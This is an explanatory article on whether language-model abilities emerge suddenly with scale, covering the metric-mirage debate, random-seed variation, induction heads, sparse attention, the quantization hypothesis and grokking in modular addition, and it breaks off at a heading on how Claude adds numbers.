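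The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. For an answer of *L* tokens, the chance that every token is correct is therefore *e* to the power of minus *L* times the average loss per token. If each tenfold increase in model size halves this loss, from 1.6 to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the share of correct five-token answers rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, 13.5% and 36.8%. The larger models would look as if they had suddenly gained an ability, even though the loss had fallen steadily.

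Such a curve also looks sharper when the test has too few questions or there are too few large models to plot. A small model with a true accuracy of 0.03% has about an even chance of getting no answers right even on a test of 2,000 problems, and it then appears to lack the ability altogether. OpenAI trained no version of GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion weights, so any improvement across that 13-fold range appears on the chart as a single step, however gradual it would have been.

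### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the idea on four sizes of GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As the models grew, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped when only whole answers counted, but improved gradually when the same outputs were scored by how many tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct them. They then generated many more test problems and found that even the smallest model scored above chance on whole answers. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer at roughly the rate that *p^L* predicts.

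This last result is probably the most convincing, because the formula could easily have failed there. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but as the authors say, this is false, since a missed carry can make several digits wrong at once.

The evidence for smoothness is thinner because it comes from four models, the largest of which is much bigger than the next. OpenAI's original scores allow a rough check. If each digit of a three-digit subtraction is one token, a model that scored 94.2% would have got about 98% of digits right, and one that scored under 10% would have got at most 46% right. The expected number of wrong digits per answer then falls from at least 1.6 to about 0.06. Whole-answer scoring exaggerated the difference between the two models, but the difference is still large when we count digits.

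Schaeffer and colleagues checked which BIG-Bench metrics showed sudden jumps. If the jumps came from the models themselves, they should appear under every reasonable metric. The jumps that Wei had labelled by hand appeared under only 4 of 39 metrics, and two of those metrics accounted for more than 92% of the jumps. One requires the output to match the target exactly. The other gives a point on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. The 92% would mean more if we also knew what share of all BIG-Bench results used those two metrics.

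They also warned that searching many combinations of task, metric and model family will turn up a few striking curves by luck. About 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give 88,000 combinations, though they put the total at about a million.

In the last test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they defined a new score, the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff. For certain cutoffs, the larger networks suddenly appeared to acquire the ability to rebuild images. The researchers got the same effect with transformers that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when the model classified every character in a sequence correctly.

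These demonstrations prove that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but not that every published jump came about this way. The paper says that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and that nothing in it should be read as denying that models can have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less careful when he told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

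### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

People who use a calculator need the whole answer to be right. A bank transfer with four of its five digits right is still wrong, and a program with one faulty line may not run. For such purposes, whole-answer accuracy is the right measure and the jump is real. Schaeffer and colleagues mostly accept this, writing that the best metric depends on what people want. In these cases their formula explains the jump, and a developer who had tracked *p* in small models could have used it to predict the jump.

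Wei and colleagues had also considered, a year earlier, whether the metric caused the jumps. They took three BIG-Bench tasks with written answers and applied measures that give partial credit, such as the translation score BLEU, but the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues later showed by simulation that BLEU drops sharply when the error rate rises a little, so it's a poor control. Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on six tasks, and on all of them it improved while the ordinary score was still near chance. Both groups agree that small models get better at these tasks before the score shows it. They disagree on how far this answers the question of whether the metric creates the jumps, and Wei and colleagues point out that the falling loss couldn't be used to predict the scale at which the score would jump.

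Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists didn't think the argument had fully dispelled emergence. The argument is weaker for multiple-choice questions, for example. If the answer is a single letter, *L* is 1 and errors don't compound across tokens. Accuracy depends on whether the right option has a higher probability than each of the wrong ones. In three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss fell for right and wrong options together as models grew. Accuracy rose only when the two losses separated at a certain size. Multiple-choice scores are therefore hard to forecast even from a steady trend in the probability of the right answer, because they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong ones.

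To answer this, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so that lower is better. The jumps disappeared. However, a Brier score can improve without the model getting better at answering the questions. A model that puts all its probability on one of four options at random is right a quarter of the time and has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it spreads its probability evenly instead, its score improves to 0.75, even though it is still guessing. Wei and colleagues reported that larger LaMDA models do give less extreme probabilities, which may explain some of the smooth improvement in the rescored results.

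Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made this objection about the Brier score in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, and also ran a large experiment. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and used 12 tasks to test copies saved throughout training. They also trained 28 smaller models on different amounts of text. When they plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of size, models of all sizes fell on nearly the same curve. A small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large one trained for a short time if both had reached the same loss.

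On eight of the tasks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%. The four tasks were multi-subject exams in English (MMLU) and Chinese (C-Eval), and school mathematics problems in each language. The researchers repeated the exam analysis using the probability of the right answer and the Brier score. The turning point stayed at the same loss, and at higher losses the Brier score was no better than 0.75.

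This accounts neatly for the older observations. Within a family of models trained on the same amount of text, the loss depends on size roughly as follows:

*loss = floor + (constant ÷ number of weights)^α*

where the floor is a level that no increase in size can get below. Each value of the loss then corresponds to one size, so a threshold in loss looks like a threshold in size. OpenAI trained every version of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which is just this situation. The formula also shows how the threshold size can fall when developers train on more or better text.

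*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found much the same in small models that learned to recall earlier sequences. Larger models gained the abilities after fewer training examples, but at about the same loss as smaller ones. The exception was the model labelled "tiny", which differed somewhat on one measure.

Du and colleagues propose redefining emergent abilities as those that appear only below a certain loss. This is better than defining them by model size, but loss depends on the training text and on how the software splits it into tokens, so nobody can apply the figure of 2.2 to another company's model. The definition also doesn't explain why four quite different tasks share a threshold. Du and colleagues suggest that improvement starts later on harder tasks. They also note that a reading test with much the same multiple-choice format as MMLU had no threshold,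 which is evidence that the format isn't the whole reason.

A theoretical result also counters the metric argument. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. Changing the metric can't give the ability to a model with too few layers. This shows that some tasks have real thresholds, but not that GPT-3's arithmetic is one of them, given how well smaller models add today. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps and leave others.

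### Models that differ only in their random seed

Nearly all of these graphs show one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the same model is trained many times with only the random seed changed. The seed is the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training data.

The researchers first trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 models at each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote their answers backwards and had markers for the position of each digit, which earlier work had found to help. At many sizes, some models added the longer numbers well and others hardly at all, with few in between.

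The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. If successful runs score 90% and failed ones 0%, and the chance of success rises from 10% to 30%, 50% and 70% as the models grow, the average score rises steadily from 9% to 27%, 45% and 63%. But a researcher with one run at each size would see only scores of 0% or 90%, with a jump wherever a failed run is followed by a successful one at the next size. With the same data and settings, Zhao and colleagues could pick some seeds that gave a clear case of emergence and others that gave a nearly straight line.

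There was also a real threshold, at a different point. Single-layer models of every width tested were perfect on the lengths they had trained on but never managed longer numbers. The two groups appeared quite abruptly, at three layers in one series of models and at two attention heads per layer in another. Models of those sizes could learn the task, but most runs still failed, so someone with only one run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

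The researchers then checked whether their metric had split the models into two groups. Exact matching marks a whole answer wrong if even one token is wrong, so its smooth counterpart is the loss on the worst token in each answer. Measured this way, the models still formed two clusters. This result fits poorly with both a strong version of the mirage argument, which implies that a smooth measure would merge the clusters, and the idea that each ability switches on at a definite model size.

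Training a large language model 200 times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues used a substitute. They took Qwen2.5, an earlier Alibaba model, in the version with 0.5 billion weights, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most models scored near zero. With 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around or above that level. The version with 1.5 billion weights did so reliably with only 10%. The split also appeared when the researchers measured loss on the questions, and a statistical test confirmed it. The general training losses of the same 80 models formed a single smooth peak, so they did not reveal the split.

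A score near zero on a four-option test means that the model isn't producing valid answers. These models therefore mainly learned, or failed to learn, the multiple-choice format, along with a little knowledge, so the experiment is weaker evidence about reasoning than the benchmark's name suggests. The experiment also involved repairing damaged models instead of training new ones.

A third experiment avoids both problems, though it uses an artificial language. The researchers trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fit both a correct rule based on grammatical structure and a shallow one based on word order. Test sentences then showed which rule each model had learned. Three-layer models typically scored about 70% and applied neither rule consistently. Six-layer models were more consistent,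 but not always more correct. Most scored 100%, while some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule perfectly.

The results also fit ordinary language models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Pythia, a family of open models with ten differently seeded versions at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, and saved copies of each version from throughout training. In one test, the prompt counts from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and the model has to continue with 9. Every version at the two largest sizes learned this, but some at the smaller sizes never did. Versions of the same size learned it at very different times, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

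In the runs that the paper plots, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then shot up between one saved copy of the model and the next. The argument that the metric creates the jump doesn't apply here, because the measure is the probability of a single-token answer, so errors can't compound over a long answer and there is no cutoff to cross. However, these jumps happened during training, not as models got larger, and the main tests use one prompt each. A broad benchmark that mixes many such small skills could still improve smoothly, because the model would learn each skill at a different time.

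### Sudden, unpredictable and unexplained

People debating emergence tend to confuse whether an ability arrives suddenly with whether anyone could have predicted it and whether anyone can explain it. An ability can easily be sudden, unpredictable or unexplained without being the other two.

The loss falls gradually and is highly predictable. Wei and colleagues cite work in which simple curves fit it over more than seven orders of magnitude of training effort. Yet a forecast of the loss doesn't explain what the model will be computing at that loss. Accuracy on long sums can jump suddenly and still be predictable, if *p* rises steadily and someone has measured it. But the formula takes *p* as given, so it doesn't explain how a network comes to produce the right digit.

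Forecasts do worst on the abilities that interest people most. When the score depends on a threshold in loss, small models score at chance, so their results show no visible trend to extend. Du and colleagues' 28 smaller models, trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed at chance on the four late-starting tasks. Once one model has crossed the threshold, a developer who uses the same data and tokens can work out when the next one will. No threshold is known for an ability that no model has yet shown, and Du and colleagues say that further tipping points may or may not exist.

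One way round this is to train small models specifically on a task that usually only larger models can do. Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment in which Snell and others (2024) did this, and some of the models managed the task at a smaller size than usual. This suggests that the smaller models already had the capacity, but ordinary training text contained too few examples of the task. A developer could use this method to get early warning of a particular dangerous skill, provided that someone has thought of the skill and written training examples for it.

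Chance also limits forecasts. If a training run's success depends on its random seed, the best possible forecast for that run is a probability, and estimating it takes many runs at each model size. Researchers can do that with models of 410 million weights, but a company usually trains its largest model only once. We don't know how much seeds matter at that scale. Success became more reliable with size in most of these experiments, so the largest models may be fairly uniform from run to run on easy skills but still vary on the hardest ones they can learn.

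This makes the mirage argument less reassuring. If researchers find a smooth curve only by rescoring old outputs, they find it too late for it to serve as a warning. To get a warning in time, a developer has to choose a sensitive measure for the ability in advance, use enough test questions to detect success rates well under 1%, and keep measuring while the ordinary score is still zero.

An ability can also appear suddenly and be hard to predict, yet be comparatively well explained. In the counting test, nobody could have predicted from a Pythia model's size exactly when it would learn to write the final 9. But Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of the missing performance by copying a few attention patterns from the model saved just after the jump into the one saved just before it.

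## Repeating a pattern from the prompt

If a Pythia model is given the numbers from 1 to 9, then from 1 to 8, and continues with 9, it is repeating a pattern from its prompt. Researchers have tied the sudden gain in this ability to a known mechanism more firmly than in any other case, though the task looks trivial next to arithmetic. The mechanism is a pair of attention heads in different layers, and researchers call the later one an induction head.

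### Two heads and a short string

In the text "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs", "Mrs" is A and "Dursley" is B, assuming each word is one token. The pair of heads applies the rule that if B followed A earlier in the text, B should follow A again.

In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds a record of that earlier token to the residual stream at the current position. The stream at "Dursley" then contains both the current token, "Dursley", and the information that "Mrs" came before it.

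The induction head sits in a later layer. At the final "Mrs", its query encodes "Mrs". Its key at "Dursley" also encodes "Mrs", because it uses what the previous-token head wrote there. The query and key match, so the induction head puts most of its attention on "Dursley". It then copies that token's identity into the stream at the final position, which raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token.

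The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. Researchers therefore test for induction heads with a sequence of random tokens that they repeat once:

*prefix-matching score = average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first copy*

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, while a random head would score about 0.01. A high score doesn't show how a head repeats a pattern. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) saw evidence of another method in GPT-2, where the earlier head fetches the position of the previous "Mrs" and the later head moves one place forward from it.

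### A bump in the loss curve

Models usually predict the later tokens of a text better than the early ones, since they have more text to go on. Olsson and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, called this in-context learning and measured it as follows:

*in-context learning = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token*

They followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between the 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth training tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. For the large models, the rise took perhaps 1–2% of training.

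Induction heads formed in the same window of training. The loss also briefly fell more steeply than before, producing a bump in the loss curve. One-layer models had no bump and no induction heads, and their in-context learning barely improved, as one would expect if the mechanism needs two heads in succession.

Olsson and colleagues also compared predictions for the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after the change. The models became better at finishing "Dursleys" when the name came up again, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

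The timing could still be a coincidence. Models may learn at that point to combine layers in general, with induction heads being one of several results. Olsson and colleagues tested this with two kinds of intervention. In one, they changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous position's key into the current one, which is otherwise the job of the previous-token head. One-layer models then did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual.

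They also removed attention heads from trained models, one at a time. In small models without MLP layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. The results suggested the same for small models with MLP layers, but were harder to interpret because attention and MLP layers can produce an effect together. *Reading Without a Reader* gives an example of this difficulty from the Pythia model with 70 million weights, where removing the top induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, but removing the MLP layer at the same depth lowered it by 2.16.

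Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their largest models, which had up to 13 billion weights, and sometimes had only 15 saved copies from all of training. They could show only that the changes happened together, and they labelled this evidence correlational.

### Copying and other ways of learning from a prompt

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size. One head in their 13-billion-parameter model copied random sequences like any induction head, but it also handled lists such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. A head that can match similar lines as well as identical ones could do much more than copy.

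Later work has mostly gone against this broad proposal. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The output of a function-vector head encodes the task a prompt demonstrates. If a researcher adds that output to a model that has seen no useful examples, the model often does the task anyway.

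Some heads score fairly high on both measures, so Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the best function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the function-vector heads badly hurt the ability to learn a task from ten examples, while removing the induction heads hurt it about as little as removing random heads. On Olsson's measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division. Much of the disagreement therefore came from using "in-context learning" to refer to two different abilities.

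Yin and Steinhardt also noticed that many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and suggested that copying helps a model learn the more abstract skill. To test a related idea, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model with a billion weights in the usual way, and another with a loss that ignored every token the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier match. These made up 31.7% of the tokens.

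After 5,000 updates, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, and the altered one did so 13.3% of the time. A third model, for which the researchers ignored the same number of tokens at random, scored 93.5%, so the drop wasn't simply due to the loss of training signal. In the altered model, induction heads no longer formed suddenly. Yet it learned tasks that copying can't solve, such as naming Egypt's capital after two examples with other countries, at about the same point in training as the ordinary model. By the end of training, it averaged 19.5% on 34 such tasks, and the ordinary model averaged 20.6%. When the researchers made sure that the right answer never appeared among the examples, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%.

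These models are weak, and we can't infer much about harder tasks from their low scores. But the experiment separates copying from other learning from prompts, which normally appears at the same time. The bump in the loss curve marks when the models learn to copy, and at least some of the other learning doesn't depend on copying.

### Why attention is slow to start and then sudden

Identifying a mechanism in a finished model doesn't explain why it appeared so abruptly during training. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) derives a possible reason from a model simple enough to analyze exactly. The model receives *T* random vectors, and the right answer depends only on the last. It has to learn which vector to attend to and what to do with it.

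At the start, attention is spread evenly, so the relevant vector contributes only 1/*T* of the input to the rest of the model. The weights that process it get a faint signal and improve very slowly. Attention gets no signal at all until those weights have improved a little, because attending to the right place makes no difference while the model can't use what is there. After that, each improvement in one strengthens the signal for the other, and the loss suddenly drops. The length of the initial plateau is roughly:

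*plateau ∝ T × √d ÷ B*

where *d* is the length of each vector and *B* is the number of times the relevant vector appears in the sequence. Small transformers trained on a more realistic version of the task showed the same tendencies, though with different exponents. In a minimal copying task, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length.

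In ordinary text, the timing of induction heads turns out to be remarkably predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size *B* (here the number of text sequences that the model sees per update) and the context size *C* (the number of tokens in each sequence), and fitted this formula:

*tokens read before induction heads form ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38*

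The predictions correlated with the observed points at 0.986. Pythia models train on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, and for that batch size the formula predicts that the rise begins after about 820 million tokens, or 390 updates. Yin and Steinhardt report that induction heads appear in Pythia at around update 1,000. The two figures are compatible because the formula predicts the start of the rise, and Yin and Steinhardt looked at only eight saved copies of each model.

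The training text must also contain enough repetition. When Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text in which pairs of tokens rarely recurred, or in which the first token of a pair poorly predicted the second, no induction heads formed. This is a good training explanation by the standards of the field because it identifies which properties of the data favor induction heads and roughly when they will form, so the ability is predictable even though it appears suddenly.

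### Finding the moment of the jump

In June 2026, Baherwani and colleagues asked whether other skills depend on attention in the same way. Each of their 50 Pythia versions has 154 saved copies: one from the start of training, ten from updates 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one from every 1,000th update up to 143,000.

The researchers counted a skill as present if the model's most probable continuation of a test prompt was the right token. If the final saved copy of the model passed, they tested a copy from the middle of training, then kept halving the range that had to contain the change. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. It works only if the model doesn't lose the answer after learning it, which they checked.

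Apart from counting, the test prompts required the model to finish a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and work out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. The last task is the hardest. If the sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John give something away, the next name should be Mary. Most versions with roughly as many weights as the smallest GPT-2 never learned to do this.

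On these prompts too, the probability of the right token rose sharply between one saved copy of a model and the next. For most of training, however, the copies are 1,000 updates apart, and a model is trained on about two billion tokens in that time. "Sudden" here means within less than 1% of the training run, and the rise could be fairly gradual within that gap.

The researchers then compared the copies on either side of each jump. They ran the prompt through the later copy and recorded each head's attention pattern, meaning how much it attends to each earlier position. They inserted one pattern at a time into the earlier copy, without changing its weights, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. Finally, they inserted the patterns from the 16 heads with the largest effects all at once.

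This brought out the skill in a model that had not yet learned it and recovered most of the difference between the two copies, though using fewer heads recovered less. In the counting test, the important heads included one that attends to the previous token and one that attends to the token to be copied, the same pair as in an induction circuit. In the sentence about Mary and John, one head attended strongly to "John" before the jump and mostly to "Mary" after it.

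The earlier copy could evidently already turn the right attention into the right answer. But in a copying task the right attention pattern directly identifies the answer, so inserting it provides much of the solution. The researchers also chose the 16 heads using the same prompt on which they measured the effect. In seven of the versions with 410 million weights, they checked whether different copying prompts led to the same choice of heads. On average, 23% of the heads chosen for either of two prompts were chosen for both, compared with 5% by chance, which suggests a shared mechanism with a lot of variation.

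Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned the skills earlier on average, while Aoyama and colleagues found that model size had no significant effect on when induction heads form. Both findings may hold because Aoyama and colleagues recorded when a head starts to show the pattern, whereas Baherwani and colleagues recorded when a whole model gets a particular prompt right. A small model may form its induction heads as early as a large one but need much longer before they outweigh the other influences on its answer.

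Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences between versions to the random starting weights. But van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), who trained most of these models, report in *PolyPythias* that the seed also changed how the training text was shuffled and divided into batches. Either the starting weights or the order or batching of the text could have caused a model to learn a skill late.

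### Supplying the pattern during training

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary language, so Baherwani and colleagues built tasks in which they did know it. In the linear-map task, the model sees 16 random bits and must produce 16 new ones. Each new bit depends on three of the old bits, and is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1:

*new bits = A × old bits (mod 2)*

*A* is a fixed table of zeros and ones that records which old bits affect each new bit. The model is not given the table, so it must learn from examples which old bits to attend to.

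A one-layer transformer with eight heads made no progress for long stretches, and then its loss fell in sharp steps. At one step the researchers examined closely, the model had learned a single row of the table. At the same moment, two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly focused on the right bits.

Next they added the true table to the heads' attention scores from the start of training, and the plateaus disappeared. In a harder version, where each new bit depends on eight of the 16 old ones, a model without the table had made almost no progress after 10,000 updates, while a model with it finished training in under 1,000. Once the network attended to the right bits, it could easily work out whether a number was odd.

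The second task used cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The attention pattern the model needs is simple, but it is harder to find in longer rows. With rows of 512 cells, the model learned nothing in 10,000 updates. When the researchers biased the model's attention toward the relevant cells, the learning plateau lasted only about 100 updates, regardless of row length.

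This is stronger evidence than the patching, because the researchers intervened on learning itself. Models with more heads learned faster, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern, which may explain why size helps. Part of the difficulty comes from the transformer's design. Another design, MLP-Mixer, combines positions through a fixed learned table instead of attention. It learned the linear map about ten times faster but did worse on the automata.

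Both artificial tasks have an important limitation, which the researchers acknowledge: the layout of the sequence fixes the right positions in advance. An induction head has to find its target by content, wherever it appears, and learning to do that may be a different problem.

### Many small jumps and one smooth curve

If models gain skills in jumps, it is odd that their loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation known as the quantization hypothesis. It holds that what a model learns consists of separate units, or quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. A quantum could be a fact or a small procedure. Models learn the most useful ones first, and the usefulness of the rest falls off in a regular way:

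*share of tokens that need the k-th quantum ∝ 1 ÷ k^(α+1)*

Suppose that every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it. After a model has learned the first *n*, the remaining loss comes from all the quanta it still lacks, and adding these up gives:

*loss ≈ floor + constant ÷ n^α*

This is the smooth curve researchers observe when they make models larger. For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured *α* at about 0.083. At that rate, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 4,200 times as many quanta, so a single quantum has little visible effect on the curve. Copying is an exception. It helps with so much of the text, as Şahin and colleagues' figure of 31.7% of tokens suggests, that this one mechanism could leave a bump in the overall curve.

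Michaud and colleagues showed that the idea works when the data have the right structure. They trained small networks on a mixture of 500 puzzles, some far more common than others. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, generally starting with the common ones, but the average loss fell smoothly.

Real language fits the hypothesis less neatly. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. This is consistent with the hypothesis if most tokens need several quanta, but that assumption makes the hypothesis hard to refute. The researchers also grouped 10,000 tokens by how a small model's weights would have to change to predict each one better, hoping that each group would match a skill. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing numbered sequences. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of 1.24, with an uncertainty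 of at least 0.2, which is compatible with the predicted 1.08 but also with many other values.

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that their theory predicts well how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training time.

Baherwani and colleagues regard the jumps they found as support for the hypothesis, and the numbered-list skill, which they took from Michaud's groups, did arrive suddenly. But under the hypothesis, models also learn quanta in order of usefulness. Versions of the same size, trained on the same text, learned the same skill at widely different times, so the order can only be a tendency. Average accuracy on broader tests is much steadier. Van der Wal and colleagues found only two outliers when they compared it across the 50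 Pythia models. One would expect this if many separate skills arrive at random times and the differences largely cancel out.

### From one token to reasoning

The largest model in these patching experiments has 410 million weights, and GPT-3 had more than 400 times as many. In each test the model predicts only the next token, and Baherwani and colleagues describe the skills as relatively elementary. Within one task, the jump came at different times for different prompts. The researchers suspect that a model may learn a procedure at one point and learn when to apply it at another.

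This account may extend to reasoning, but that is an inference, since none of these experiments tested a chain of facts. A model that answers a question in two steps has to find one fact and use it to find the next, and an induction circuit already works by passing the result of one attention head to another. If each step needs its own attention pattern, and each pattern takes a long time to learn, the ability to follow longer chains should appear later and just as abruptly. Reasoning also requires a model to transform what it finds, which the artificial tasks made easy by design.

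Researchers could use patching to test how much of reasoning comes from learning where to attend. They could take a model that has just begun to answer two-step questions and insert its attention patterns into a copy saved before it could answer them. If the earlier copy still failed, it would probably be missing something in how it processes the information, most likely in its MLP layers. Learning where to attend would then explain much less of reasoning than it does of copying.

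## Adding two numbers

An induction head only has to find the right token and copy it. Addition requires more than copying because the answer to 36 + 59 isn't in the prompt, so the network has to compute it from the two numbers that its attention heads bring together. Researchers have a nearly complete explanation of how a tiny network that only adds does this, and several partial explanations for models that people use.

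### A clock with 113 hours

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113, much as 9 + 5 gives 2 on a 12-hour clock. They trained the network repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

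The model soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the unseen pairs, so it had memorised its examples. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late, sudden generalisation grokking.

The finished network puts each number on a circle. The number *a* gets an angle, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle:

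*angle of a = w × a, where w = 2π × k ÷ 113*

The whole number *k* sets how far round the circle each step of 1 goes. This network used five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), so it had five circles. To add two numbers it adds their angles, and passing a full turn takes care of the remainder. Since it has only cosines and sines to work with, it combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

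*cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)*

*sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)*

Each possible answer *c* then gets a score, which adds up one term from each circle:

*score of c = sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five values of w*

A cosine is never larger than 1, and it equals 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. At the right answer, the cosine is 1 on all five circles.

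Take 50 + 80, which is 130, or 17 after removing 113. On the circle with *k* = 14, 50 is at 70.1° and 80 is at 328.1°. The angles add up to 398.2°, which is the same direction as 38.2°, and that is where 17 is. The first identity gives 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528 ≈ 0.79, the cosine of 38.2°. Here are the scores for the right answer and two wrong ones, with equal weight for each circle:

| Answer *c* | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
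|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The numbers 25 and 17 are hard to distinguish on the first circle, because eight steps around it come within about 3° of a full turn. The circles with *k* = 35 and *k* = 52 rule out 25.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. The cosine formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activity with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output badly hurt performance. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was apparently noise.

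### Gradual change beneath the sudden gain

After identifying the five frequencies, the researchers measured how much copies of the network from earlier in training relied on them. They used two measurements, which they called progress measures. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept in its output. The excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. Memorised answers don't depend on a few particular frequencies, so the excluded loss stays low as long as the network relies on memorised answers.

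The network memorised the training answers in the first 1,400 passes. From then until about pass 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was replacing its memorised answers with a trigonometric method, though its test scores did not show this. Test performance improved suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the network discarded the memorised answers.

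The likely cause is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each update. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than a memorised table, so weight decay favours it once it exists. The networks grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularisation, and the delay disappeared with enough training data. Barez and colleagues describe later work that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. That theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising if it continues training on too few examples.

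This is one of the very few cases with good explanations of both the mechanism and how it developed during training. The progress measures track the mechanism that produces the answers, so they do more than make a jump look smooth by rescoring old outputs. But the researchers had to understand the finished network before they could define the measures, and they say they cannot predict when such a jump will come.

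### How Claude adds 36 and 59, and how it says it does

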